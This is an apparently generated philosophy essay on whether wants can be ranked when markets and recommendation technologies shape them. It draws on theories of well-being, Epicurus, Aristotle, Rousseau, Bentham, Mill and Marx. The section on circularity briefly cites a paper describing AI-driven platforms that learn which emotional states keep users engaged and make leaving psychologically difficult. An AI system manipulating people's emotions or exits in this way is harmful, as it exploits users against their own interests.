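# Better and worse wants: whether preferences can be ranked when economies and technologies shape them

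## What it means to call one want better than another

Moral philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether some human wants are better than others. In everyday life people do rank wants, and most would put a wish to learn the piano above a craving for a cigarette. Such rankings are harder to defend when wants come from the economy and the technologies people live with, because people then judge these arrangements by wants that the arrangements helped to produce. Economists call preferences endogenous when institutions, goods or technologies produce or change them.

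*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, gives the example that YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Suppose that on Friday the listener had no interest in a certain band. She plays one song, another follows automatically, and by Sunday night she wants to hear everything the band ever recorded. YouTube has nearly all of it, and she listens, enjoys it and has no complaint. This leaves open whether the want was a good one to acquire and, separately, whether her satisfaction counts in favour of the system that led her to it.

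### Wants, preferences, needs and values

*Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes two senses in which a person can want, or desire, something. In the behavioural sense, she wants whatever she is disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get. In a more robust sense, she wants only what genuinely attracts her. A listener who keeps pressing play at one in the morning may still love each song, or she may want the next one only in the behavioural sense.

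To call one want better than another is to rank the wants themselves by their worth, whereas a preference ranks the things someone might have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y", which logicians write X ≻ Y. They use the same symbol for the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, because the two relations seem to obey the same rules. For instance, if X ranks above Y, Y cannot also rank above X. A list of what a person picks, in order, therefore looks exactly like a list of what it would be best for her to pick. A ranking of wants can place some above others without comparing every pair, just as a person can have preferences but be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

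Economists often infer preferences from choices. On the simplest definition of revealed preference, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. This definition is attractive because choices are observable, but they can easily mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna can have the last piece of fruit in the basket, an apple, or nothing, and she takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. The definition implies that Erna is indifferent between an apple and no dessert, but she likes apples and declined this one only because taking the last piece of fruit would be impolite. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. For example, Marty, an invented character in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, may prefer that no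 hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

Stated preferences, the ones people report in words, cover such cases, but they depend on how the question is asked. Kanwal and Tran cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people favour a medical treatment when they hear its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities are identical. Answers also shift when researchers ask people to rate or price options instead of choosing between them. Stated preferences can also differ from choices. The listener's playing history puts the band first, but on Monday morning she may say that she would rather have slept. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that a preference is a disposition that depends on beliefs, rather than a pattern of behaviour or a mental state. If he is right, choices and answers are both fallible evidence of preferences.

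A need, unlike a want, does not depend on desire. A person needs what she must have to avoid serious harm, as a diabetic needs insulin even while refusing it. A value is a standard by which someone judges what is worth wanting, such as honesty or health. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes people as building their preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but not the same thing. The distinction matters in practice because, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers who fine-tune language models on human judgements substitute preferences for values and then treat those preferences as uniform and static.

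### Three theories of well-being

Many rankings of wants depend on an account of well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is ultimately good *for* a person. This excludes the serenity of a Vermeer, which is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting, and wealth, which is good for people only as a means. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division for which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cites Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

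Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure chiefly by its duration and intensity. For a hedonist, one want is better than another only because pursuing it brings more pleasure or less pain, so the listener's new want rates well unless it deprives her of greater pleasures elsewhere. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that it was unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in. They evidently think it better to want to write a novel than to want the feeling of having written one. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so pleasure itself may explain why the machine repels them. The Stanford Encyclopedia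 of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick run through the example.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The view became dominant because welfare economists found pleasure hard to measure and compare between people, and turned to preferences that choices could reveal. It easily explains what the user of an experience machine lacks, since she wants to write a novel and has only the experience of writing one. Different versions of the theory allow different rankings of wants.

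If only present desires count, the stronger want is the better one, and an angry adolescent who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother is best off doing so. Adding up satisfaction over a whole life avoids this result, but Parfit raises a problem for this approach. Suppose someone can start taking a free, always available drug that will give her a powerful desire for it every morning. She will get no pleasure from taking it but will suffer severely without it. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, so if we simply add up satisfied desires, she should become an addict.

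Calling a want "better" can mean two different things, as Parfit's example of the addict shows. It can mean that satisfying the want is good for a person who already has it, which is true of the addict who craves the drug each morning. It can also mean that the want is good to have, but the addict gains nothing by having the craving. Much of the dispute about wants that markets and machines produce concerns the second meaning, although most of the evidence, such as sales and hours of viewing, is at best relevant to the first.

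A desire theorist can deal with the addiction case by giving priority to global desires, those about the shape of one's life as a whole, since most people would rather not be addicts. The orphan monk needs a different answer, because he entered training at the earliest age and chooses to remain only because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. For him, the theorist appeals to informed desires, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls's grass-counter, as the encyclopedia retells the case, is a challenge to this version too. She is a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Others take the case as proof that information alone is not enough, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*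 (2020) makes the related objection that appealing to informed preferences does little about self-harming or unethical ones. Aristotle's objection is more fundamental. He holds that people want to write a great novel because they think it a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy a desire. If he is right, ranking wants depends on first ranking the things wanted.

Objective list theorists accept that order. They hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people for reasons other than pleasure or desire, and that a better want is one directed at something on the list. They disagree about why an item belongs there. Perfectionists say it develops capacities central to human nature, others say it meets a basic need, and others again say the items have nothing in common except that each makes a life go better. Critics call the approach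 elitist because it implies that a thing can benefit people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Hybrid theorists respond that a good on the list benefits a person only if the person does enjoy or want it. On a hybrid view, the listener's weekend may count as good for her if serious attention to music is on the list, because her pleasure in it is real.

A person can accept a list that sets a demanding standard for which wants are better and still oppose all paternalistic interference. Some readers attribute roughly this position to John Stuart Mill.

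### Four grounds for a ranking

A critic of the listener's weekend might appeal to any of four things:

- **Object:** what the want is for. The critic may think the music trivial.
- **Origin:** how the want arose. An automated queue produced it, with no decision on her part.
- **Endorsement:** whether she stands behind it. She may wish she did not care about the band, as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes.
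- **Consequences:** what satisfying it leads to, for her and for others. She may arrive at work exhausted, or she may take up the guitar.

These grounds vary independently. A violinist may have started playing because a parent bullied her into it, but now love the violin, stand by that love and play superbly. Only the origin of her want is bad. Someone else may choose mountaineering after long and free reflection, and die climbing. Anyone who calls one want better than another should therefore say which ground they mean, and what happens when the grounds conflict.

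Theories of well-being judge wants by different features. Objective list theorists look mainly at what is wanted, hedonists at the consequences for pleasure and pain, and desire theorists, in all but the simplest versions, at whether the person in some way endorses the want. A want's origin matters directly only if the objective list includes autonomy, so that running one's own life in an informed and reflective way is part of what makes it good. This is awkward for the theories, because origin is what troubles most people about wants that advertising or recommendation systems produce.

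### Why origins do not settle worth, and what they do settle

Inferring that a want is worthless from the way it arose is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by its source alone. Almost no one would want to read, play chess or live under fair laws without having learned to. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* gives the example of the iPad, which nobody would want if Apple had not made it. It also quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1961 that dismissing every desire that is not innate means dismissing all of human culture.

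The origin of a want can still be evidence of whether its object is worth wanting. A teacher who loves chess and wants her pupils to love it has some reason, though a fallible one, to think it worth loving. A process that would instil a taste for anything that held people's attention provides no such reason, so a person who acquires a want that way has to judge the object afresh. Knowing how a want arose can also lead a person to stop endorsing it. Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras his firm sells, because liking them helps him sell. When he loses the job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers how he came to like them and does not act on the desire. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. This section needs only the weaker claim that people stop endorsing some wants once they see clearly how they acquired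 them, but continue to endorse others, such as most people's love of reading.

The circularity problem arises when a producer creates a want, satisfies it, and then cites the satisfaction as evidence of doing good, as Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, charged defenders of consumer production with doing. Let a person's welfare before she acquires the want be 0. Acquiring the want without being able to satisfy it lowers her welfare by *d*, and satisfying it then raises her welfare by *g*. Measured from the moment of wanting, she has gained *g*. Measured from the start, she has gained *g* − *d*, which is zero if satisfaction merely removes the lack. A surplus is possible, but the producer must show it by some measure other than the satisfaction of the want it created. For the listener, hours played can't show a surplus, but the quality of the music might, as might her enjoying the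 weekend more than she would have enjoyed the alternative, or her being glad of it a year later. Only someone who counts every satisfied desire as a gain in itself can skip this step, and that person must also recommend Parfit's drug.

Another difficulty is deciding which preferences to judge by. The listener would have done better to sleep, judged by Friday's preferences, but Sunday's preferences put the band first. A judge who always uses the later preferences will approve of any system that succeeds in changing people, while one who always uses the earlier preferences will see no benefit in an education that gives pupils new interests.

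*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says the problem grows when an AI system both observes preferences and helps produce them, for instance when a platform learns which emotional states keep people engaged or makes leaving psychologically difficult. The paper proposes also asking whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have some part in governing the systems that structure their choices. None of these conditions reduces to satisfaction, so they escape the circle, but they are conditions on the process. A person who enjoys all of them may still end up counting blades of grass, and whether that matters again depends on the object of the want and its consequences.

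The circularity problem shows only that one argument for the system fails. It doesn't show that the want itself is bad, and the listener may have found music she will always love. Calling the want bad because of where it came from would be the genetic fallacy.

### What "better" claims

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of claim a ranking is. This question belongs to metaethics, the study of what evaluative statements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Suppose someone says it is better for the listener to want to understand a song than to want the next one to start. Realists take this as a statement of fact whose truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, so a whole society could rank its wants wrongly. Constructivists also think the statement can be true, but only because it follows from the standpoint of someone reasoning about what to do. Some constructivists mean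 any reasoner, while others mean this listener with the values she already holds, in which case the correct ranking may differ from person to person. Expressivists think the speaker is mainly expressing an attitude, roughly that of favouring one want over the other, rather than describing anything. They can still argue about rankings, because attitudes may rest on false beliefs or conflict with one another.

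These readings are compatible with different theories of well-being. A hedonist, for example, may be a realist or an expressivist about the badness of pain. The readings are also distinct from David Hume's view, which appeals to many economists, that reason alone cannot oppose a passion. Humeans infer that a basic preference, one that does not derive from another preference, is open to rational criticism only for inconsistency. They usually argue from direction of fit, the idea that a belief is at fault when it fails to match the world, whereas a desire is not. If they are right, no one can justly call the grass-counter irrational. Her want may still be worse than others, because a hedonist can observe that it brings her little pleasure without accusing her of any error in reasoning.

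The circularity problem affects some metaethical views more than others. If the truth of a ranking depends on the listener's own values, then a system that shapes her values as well as her tastes has influenced the standard by which she would judge that system. Expressivists face much the same problem, because the system can also shape the attitudes that a ranking expresses. Realists avoid it in principle, because they hold that the standard stays the same even if her values change. But they still have to explain how people could discover that standard when the same economies and technologies have shaped their sense of what is valuable.

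## Human nature as the measure of wants, from Epicurus to Mill

A society that shapes people's wants may also shape the standard by which they judge them. Many philosophers tried to avoid this problem by appealing to human nature, which they took to be the same under every economy. Epicurus and Aristotle ranked wants in this way, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau used the idea to explain how civilised people came to want so much. David Hume and Jeremy Bentham rejected the main grounds for such a ranking. John Stuart Mill, whose father had raised him as a follower of Bentham, tried to restore a ranking by consulting people who had experienced different pleasures.

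### Epicurus on natural and empty desires

Epicurus, who taught in Athens until his death in 270 BC, was a hedonist, but by pleasure he meant freedom from bodily pain and mental disturbance, not feasting. His *Letter to Menoeceus* divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and the natural ones into necessary and unnecessary. A desire may be necessary for staying alive, for ridding the body of discomfort, or for happiness. His *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of forty short sayings, adds that desires which are neither natural nor necessary come from "illusory opinion". The usual examples come from a manuscript note of uncertain authorship, which Anderson (2004) reproduces in *The Principal Doctrines of Epicurus*. Wanting a drink when thirsty is natural and necessary, wanting expensive food is natural but unnecessary, and wanting to be a king or to have a statue in one's honour is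 neither natural nor necessary.

Epicurus's classes of desire differ in what happens when a desire goes unmet. Thirst hurts whatever a person believes, but missing an expensive dinner need not hurt. If someone can't bear to miss it, Epicurus blames the person's belief that he cannot live well without it, not the desire for good food. The desire for the same dinner can therefore be harmless in one person and empty in another.

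Natural desires also have a limit. Epicurus says that once the pain of hunger has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase, so bread and water give a hungry person as much pleasure as a banquet. Empty desires have no such limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005) explains that people who pursue great wealth or fame really want security, which neither can provide. No amount is therefore enough, and the pursuit exposes them to new dangers. Epicurus did not object to luxury when it was available, and thought that those who need it least enjoy it most. Diogenes Laertius, in *Life of Epicurus*, reports that Epicurus himself was content with water and plain bread.

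The Epicureans had an account of how societies produce empty desires. In the Roman poet Lucretius's history, early communities were so poor that people had to share, and scarcity limited competition. As wealth grew, people struggled over goods, and rulers came to owe their power to gold. Epicurus's remedy was to correct individuals' beliefs and advise them to stay out of politics.

Epicurus did not treat acquired wants as worthless. He considered friendship the greatest help to happiness, although he thought the earliest humans lived alone and learned friendship only later. The weak point in his ranking is the claim that pleasure stops increasing when pain ends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, replied that a state without pain is merely neutral. If they were right, a banquet may give more pleasure than bread, and someone who works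 hard to afford one need not be confused.

### Aristotle on living well and making money

Aristotle, who died in 322 BC, measured wants by what human beings can do well. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, observes that people agree in calling the highest good happiness but disagree about what happiness is. He tries to settle the matter with what philosophers now call the function argument:

1. For anything that has a function, such as a flute-player, its good lies in performing that function well.
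2. Carpenters and tanners have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so a human being presumably has one too.
3. The human function must be peculiar to human beings. This rules out nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. What remains is an active life guided by reason.
4. A good lyre-player does the same thing as any lyre-player, but does it well, which means with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
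5. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and with the best and most complete virtue if there are several. It also takes a complete life, since one good day does not make a person happy.

In Aristotle's view, two parts of the soul are rational, the part that thinks and the part that can obey reason. Appetites belong to the part that can obey, so a person can want well or badly. The better wants belong to a life of virtuous activity or support it. Aristotle thinks a life of mere enjoyment is fit for beasts, and that honour is too superficial a goal because it depends on the people who give it. Wealth cannot be the highest good because it is only useful for getting something else.

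The argument has several gaps. Carpenters have a function because other people need things built, and eyes have one because they serve the body, but it is unclear what a whole human being is for. An activity also isn't good just because only humans do it, since only humans commit fraud. Defenders reply that reason is not only unique to humans but also changes how they do everything else, including eating and perceiving. This makes reason central to human life, but it doesn't prove that using reason well is good *for* the person who does so, since a soldier may die as a result of acting excellently. Modern perfectionists, who also value the development of human capacities, need a defence that does not assume natural purposes.

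Aristotle's criticism of money-making, in the first book of the *Politics*, depends mainly on the difference between means and ends. A household needs food, clothes and tools. These are instruments, and no craft needs an unlimited supply of them, so a household can have enough. Barter stays within this limit, because people who swap wine for corn stop when they have what they need. As trade between countries grew, people adopted coins because they were easier to carry than goods. Coins then led to a kind of trade that starts with money and aims at more of it. Every craft pursues its end without limit, as medicine pursues health, so when money is the end, there is no amount at which to stop.

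Aristotle blames the endless pursuit of wealth partly on desires that people already have. Those who care about living, rather than living well, have unlimited desires and so want unlimited means to satisfy them. Others identify the good life with bodily pleasures, which seem to depend on property. But he also describes how money-making takes over other activities. Courage exists to inspire confidence and medicine to produce health, yet some people turn both into ways of getting rich. An arrangement that began as a convenience can thus change what people aim at. Thakkar (2025) argues in *Aristotle on Moneymaking* that Aristotle should have carried this critique into the rest of his political theory. Thakkar thinks Aristotle didn't do so because he saw a political community as an arrangement of offices.

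W. D. Ross, who translated the *Ethics*, thought that Aristotle's view owed too much to the ordinary Greek prejudice against trade. Meikle questions whether Aristotle's reasons are so slight that a reader can dismiss them as attitudes, and says the charge would be weaker if his hostile judgements followed from a theory. Even if the argument did begin in prejudice, that would not refute it. A merchant can accept that money is for something and still disagree about how much is enough, since a household that fears famine or hopes to endow a library has a use for a very large fortune.

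### Rousseau on needs that society creates

Rousseau, in *On the Origin of the Inequality of Mankind* (1754), often called the second Discourse, tells a conjectural history of how people came to depend on things they had once lived without. The first hut-dwellers had few wants and plenty of leisure, which they used to make conveniences unknown to their fathers. As people got used to these conveniences, they came to need them while getting almost no pleasure from them, and they suffered more from lacking them than they had ever enjoyed having them. Suppose a new convenience at first adds 5 units of pleasure to a person's day. After a year, having it makes her no happier than she was before she got it, but losing it would reduce her pleasure by 8 units.

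Rousseau thinks that comfort weakens both body and mind, so someone used to it really would suffer without it. She has no false belief for Epicurus to correct. Argument might stop a man from wanting a statue, but her need will go away only if she gets used to a different way of life.

Other wants, in Rousseau's account, arose from comparison. When people began to gather in front of their huts to sing and dance, each looked at the others and wanted to be looked at in return. The best dancer or the most eloquent speaker won the most esteem, and Rousseau traces vanity, contempt, shame and envy to these first distinctions. Since not everyone can be the best dancer, producing more cannot satisfy this kind of want for everyone, as it can the want for warmth.

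Rousseau did not condemn every want that society produced. He thought that living in families gave rise to conjugal love and parental affection, and that people were happiest in the age of huts, after vanity had appeared. He objected to later wants because they make people dependent on one another and set them against each other, not simply because they are new. His history is guesswork, based partly on what Europeans believed about peoples they called savages. His claims about habit and esteem do not depend on it, because anyone can check whether they are true of people now.

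### Hume and Bentham against ranking by kind

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone cannot oppose a passion, because only something that represents the world can be false. Thirst represents nothing, so it cannot be false in the way that a belief that there is water in the jug can be. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He allowed that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when someone chooses means that will not get her what she wants, but he said that the mistake in both cases is in the belief.

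Part of Epicurus's criticism of fame survives this argument, because a man who thinks a statue will make him secure is mistaken. But if he wants the statue only for its own sake, no one can fault him by reason alone. Hume could still judge some desires worse than others, because he based moral judgement on the approval people feel for qualities that are useful or agreeable. He could therefore call the wish to destroy the world detestable without calling it irrational.

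In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham measures a pleasure by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and by its chances of leading to more pleasure and of not leading to pain. For a group, he adds the number of people it affects. He does not include the kind of pleasure. He held elsewhere that push-pin, a simple children's game, is worth more than poetry if it gives more pleasure. He thought that even a malicious pleasure is good in itself and that only its consequences count against it. This position appeals partly because it gives no one the authority to look down on what others enjoy. Bentham complained that critics who correct popular taste interrupt people's pleasures while claiming to be their benefactors.

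Bentham can still prefer poetry for its consequences, since a reader may return to a poem for years. But this ranking depends on what people happen to enjoy. If a maker of push-pin sets taught the whole country to love the game, it would become more valuable by Bentham's measure. Bentham knew that tastes can be shaped, and he listed education, occupation, rank and government among the influences on how much pleasure a person gets from a given cause. He could object to the push-pin campaign if it reduced pleasure overall, but not because it taught people to love something trivial.

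### Mill's competent judges

Mill accepted that pleasure is the good but rejected Bentham's way of measuring it. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, quotes Mill's remark in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that it would be "absurd" to judge pleasure by quantity alone when we judge everything else by quality as well. In Mill's test, people who have experienced two pleasures judge between them. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it", that one is the more desirable.

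Mill sets a stronger condition for calling one pleasure so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. The judges must prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and must refuse to give it up for any amount of the other pleasure that their nature allows them to enjoy. Mill thought that mental pleasures generally pass this test against bodily ones. If the judges differ, the majority decides, a rule that *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* quotes. Hume had proposed something similar for the arts in a 1757 essay, in which practised and unprejudiced critics set the standard of taste.

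Critics object that this abandons hedonism. If two feelings are equally pleasant and one is better, something other than pleasure must make it better. *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* points out that the word "pleasure" is ambiguous, which may help Mill. It can mean the feeling someone gets from punting, or punting itself, as one of her pleasures. If Mill is ranking activities that people enjoy, rather than the feelings they get from them, it is not odd to say that pleasures differ in kind. This would also bring him closer to Aristotle.

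Experienced judges may disagree, however, and majority verdicts can then be circular. Suppose three judges know poetry, chess and gardening equally well. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks chess first, gardening second and poetry last, and the third ranks gardening first, poetry second and chess last. Two of the three prefer poetry to chess, two prefer chess to gardening, and two prefer gardening to poetry, so no pleasure comes out best. Near-unanimity would prevent this. A consistent judge can accept at most two of these three verdicts, so they cannot all have the support of more than two-thirds of the judges. But near-unanimity may be rare on the comparisons people argue about.

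Mill replies that no one can judge better than people who have experienced both pleasures. Even to learn which of two pains is sharper, he says, we have to ask people who have felt both. This is a good reply to Bentham, who needs judges of quantity, but it does not show that the judges will agree about quality. Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate?*, argues that Mill treats the judges' preferences as an empirical matter but relies on inconclusive evidence.

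Another difficulty is that many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. Mill says some of them are giving in to temptation, like people who ruin their health while knowing that health matters more. Others have lost the ability to enjoy anything higher. He compares this ability to a tender plant, which soon dies in most young people if their work and company give them no chance to use it. Low demand for poetry among exhausted factory workers is therefore poor evidence against poetry's value. But if Mill disqualified everyone who chose the lower pleasure, his test could never prove him wrong. He needs independent evidence of whether a person has lost the ability, such as whether workers take up reading when their hours get shorter.

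The same doubt applies to judges who choose the higher pleasure. In Victorian England, most people who knew both Greek tragedy and skittles had attended schools that honoured tragedy. Mill excludes feelings of moral obligation, but a judge may also prefer tragedy out of snobbery, a form of the wish for esteem that Rousseau described. Mill attributes people's unwillingness to sink to a lower life chiefly to a sense of dignity, and a critic may suspect that some of this is class pride. Mill's best answer is his doubt that anyone "equally susceptible" to both kinds of pleasure has ever knowingly and calmly preferred the lower. Requiring equal susceptibility would exclude both the scholar who can no longer enjoy skittles and the worker who can no longer enjoy poetry. It would also leave few judges, and Mill gives no procedure for finding them.

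Even if the right judges agreed, "preferred by the experienced" does not seem to mean the same as "better". Mill argues later in *Utilitarianism* that the only possible evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Critics answer that "desirable" means worth desiring, and people sometimes desire worthless things. Mill's position is easier to defend if he treats the judges' preferences as fallible evidence, much as buyers treat the agreement of wine tasters. But he then has to say what those preferences are evidence of, and modern theories of informed preference, which descend from his test, face much the same question.

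### What the rankings assume about human nature

Mill says that a fool who disagrees with Socrates does so because he knows only his own side of the question. But Socrates' preference is a guide for the fool only if the fool would share it after similar experience. Mill therefore has to assume that people have much the same capacities despite their different training. Epicurus makes a comparable assumption about what causes pain, and Aristotle about what human beings characteristically do. This common nature can be an independent measure of wants only if it is not a product of the economy whose effects it is supposed to measure. Thirst clearly meets that condition. The capacity to reason probably does too, although schooling and work affect how far people develop it.

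Aristotle's *Politics* shows how ranking wants by human nature can go wrong. He says that to learn what nature intends, we should study people in their best condition, not corrupt ones. But we can't tell which people are corrupt unless we already know what is natural. In the same book, he argues that some people are slaves by nature because they do not fully possess reason, and that men are naturally fit to rule women. People who are never allowed to make decisions may well seem unable to make them, so slavery could produce the trait he cites to justify it.

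Rousseau was more cautious, and in the preface to the second Discourse he calls the knowledge of humankind the most useful and most imperfect of the human sciences. If society has been changing people for thousands of years, no one alive can show what they were like before. Mill does not need to know this. He can allow education to change people a great deal, provided that those with a real chance to enjoy both kinds of pleasure end up agreeing on which is better. But that agreement would have to hold across every class and country, and Mill had no evidence on that scale. Shared bodily needs are enough to rank thirst above the desire for a statue, but ranking poetry above push-pin by Mill's test requires assuming that people of very different upbringings would agree once they could enjoy both.

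## Marx on how production creates needs

Karl Marx (1818–83) thought that people who appealed to human nature often mistook members of their own society for human beings in general. In the introduction he drafted in 1857 for the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks on economics, he mocks Adam Smith and David Ricardo for starting from a solitary hunter or fisherman. Marx says this figure is the independent individual of eighteenth-century commercial society, whom economists have projected into the past and called natural. If Marx is right, the wants they attribute to this figure may also be products of that society.

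Chitty explains in *The Early Marx on Needs* (1993) that Marx uses *Bedürfnis*, usually translated as "need", for whatever motivates people's activity, not only for what they require to survive or do well. Many of Marx's "needs" are therefore wants in the ordinary sense.

### How production shapes consumption

Marx argues that production shapes consumption as well as serving it. The economists, as he describes them, hold only that people have certain needs, producers make things that meet them, and consumption completes the process. Production supplies the things people consume, since no one can eat bread that nobody has baked, and it also determines how they consume them. "Hunger is hunger", Marx writes, but the hunger of someone who eats cooked meat with a knife and fork differs from the hunger of someone who bolts down raw meat with hands, nails and teeth. Both people lack food, but they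 want different things, and the first might go hungry for a while rather than eat what the second enjoys.

Finally, production creates the need itself. Marx says that once people are past the crudest kind of consumption, they want an object because they have perceived it. A work of art creates a public that is sensitive to art and enjoys beauty, and he thinks every other product does something similar.

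Taken literally, this last claim is too strong, because many new products find no buyers. Chitty takes it to mean that people can feel a need only if the corresponding objects have become available to them. This is plausible for specific wants, since nobody could long to hear a particular symphony before someone had composed it. It is less plausible for general wants, since people wished to fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

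Marx accepts that consumption also shapes production. A railway on which no trains run is only potentially a railway, and producers would have no purpose if nobody needed anything. He still calls production the predominant factor, because the process always starts again from production. This is a weak reason, since one could equally start a repeating cycle from the need that gives producers their purpose. But the question of ranking wants arises even if production and consumption influence each other equally, because some of people's wants would still come from what their society makes.

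In his example of art, Marx clearly approves of the want that production creates, so he cannot think a want is bad merely because a product gave rise to it. Hayek, an opponent of socialism, took the same position about a century later when he defended acquired wants.

### New needs from satisfied ones

A decade earlier, in *The German Ideology* (1845–46), Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels had described how needs grow over time. They start from the fact that people must eat, drink, dress and find shelter before they can make history. Satisfying these needs leads to new ones, both through the activity itself and through the tools people acquire for it. For instance, a family that makes a plough to grow more grain now needs iron, an ox and someone who can repair the plough, and after a good harvest it needs a barn. As needs and population increase, people enter into new social relations,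 which bring further needs.

Epicurus would have called most of these needs unnecessary, but whether something is necessary depends partly on how people already make their living. A hunter could live without iron, while a farming family that loses its plough may starve, so no list of necessities holds for every society. Rousseau noticed much the same thing about conveniences and regretted it. Marx and Engels treat the growth of needs as part of what makes up human history, and they do not want to reverse it.

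### Needs created for gain

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx is hostile to the way needs grow in a market economy. He says that under private property each person tries to create a new need in someone else, to make him dependent and get his money. The producer uses every product as bait, studies his customers' weaknesses, excites "morbid appetites" in them and then asks for payment. Above all, people come to need money, which can buy food, travel, art and political power. Marx complains, as Aristotle had, that money has no natural limit.

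Chitty traces this hostility to Marx's account of conditional exchange, in which each party hands over a product only if the other does the same. When a baker and a cobbler trade bread for shoes on these terms, each has power over the other because the other needs his product. If the baker can make the cobbler want cake as well, he can ask for more shoes, and he profits whether or not the cake does the cobbler any good.

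On Chitty's reading, Marx thought that truly human needs first develop through exchange, because exchange lets strangers produce for each other's use. But they develop in a form that sets each person's needs against everyone else's. Chitty rejects the view that Marx thought capitalism distorts people's true needs, and associates it with readers such as Herbert Marcuse, the twentieth-century critic of "false needs". If Chitty is right, Marx objects to the bargain, and the cobbler's taste for cake may be perfectly good. This interpretation fits the example of art well but fits the 1844 manuscripts less well, because there Marx also attacks the appetites themselves, calling them inhuman, unnatural and imaginary.

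Marx thought industry profits from crude wants as well as refined ones. He says that landlords made more from London's cellars than from its palaces, and that English gin shops sold workers a pleasure that was really self-stupefaction. He claims that workers in these conditions had ceased to need even light and fresh air. This is doubtful, because a family that cannot afford a room with a window may still want one badly. Wilde (1998), in *Ethical Marxism*, notes that Marx had little first-hand experience of workers' lives at the time, although he attended meetings of French and German workers in Paris.

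Marx greatly admired the gatherings of communist workers. They first met to discuss theory and spread propaganda, but in doing so they acquired a new need for one another's company, and meeting, which had been a means, became an end. He says that smoking, eating and drinking no longer brought them together. This picture was probably idealised, but it shows that he thought people could acquire a better want through what they did, without anyone selling it to them.

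### Where a critic of wants could stand

The industrial city produced both the taste for gin and the taste for political company. Marx despised the first and admired the second, so he needs a reason for ranking them other than that society produced them.

Marx's own theory makes such a ground hard to find. Suppose a factory owner's wife campaigns against gin because she thinks sobriety and thrift are better than drunkenness. Marx holds that people's moral ideas develop out of the way they produce and deal with one another, so her values have a social origin, as the drinker's thirst does. The same is true of the values of a socialist who thinks the workers should be at a meeting. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels even declare that the basis of all morality has been shattered, whether that morality recommends asceticism or enjoyment.

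A belief with a social origin can still be true, so not every ranking is wrong. But the critic cannot defend her ranking just by saying that it seems obvious, since a different upbringing would have made a different ranking seem obvious to her. She needs a reason that the drinker could also accept, or at least one that does not depend on her upbringing. A human nature common to both of them might provide that reason, but scholars have long disagreed about whether Marx believed in such a nature.

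### The dispute over human nature

The disagreement centres on the sixth of Marx's *Theses on Feuerbach*, a set of notes on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach. In it Marx writes that the human essence is, in its reality, "the ensemble of the social relations" and not an "abstraction inherent in each single individual". He wrote the notes in 1845, apparently without meaning to publish them in that form. Engels published them after Marx's death, with some corrections, as Étienne Balibar points out in *From Philosophical Anthropology to Social Ontology and Back* (2012).

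Some readers take the thesis to mean that nothing in human beings stays the same across societies. The French philosopher Louis Althusser argued that the mature Marx rejected theories of human nature altogether. Séve (1974), in *Man in Marxist Theory*, similarly describes *The German Ideology* as an "irrevocable rupture with philosophical humanism", although he adds that it replaces abstract man with real people. Others think Marx kept the idea of human nature but held that each way of producing has its own human nature. On either view, a critic cannot say that gin frustrates a nature the drinker shares with people in every age.

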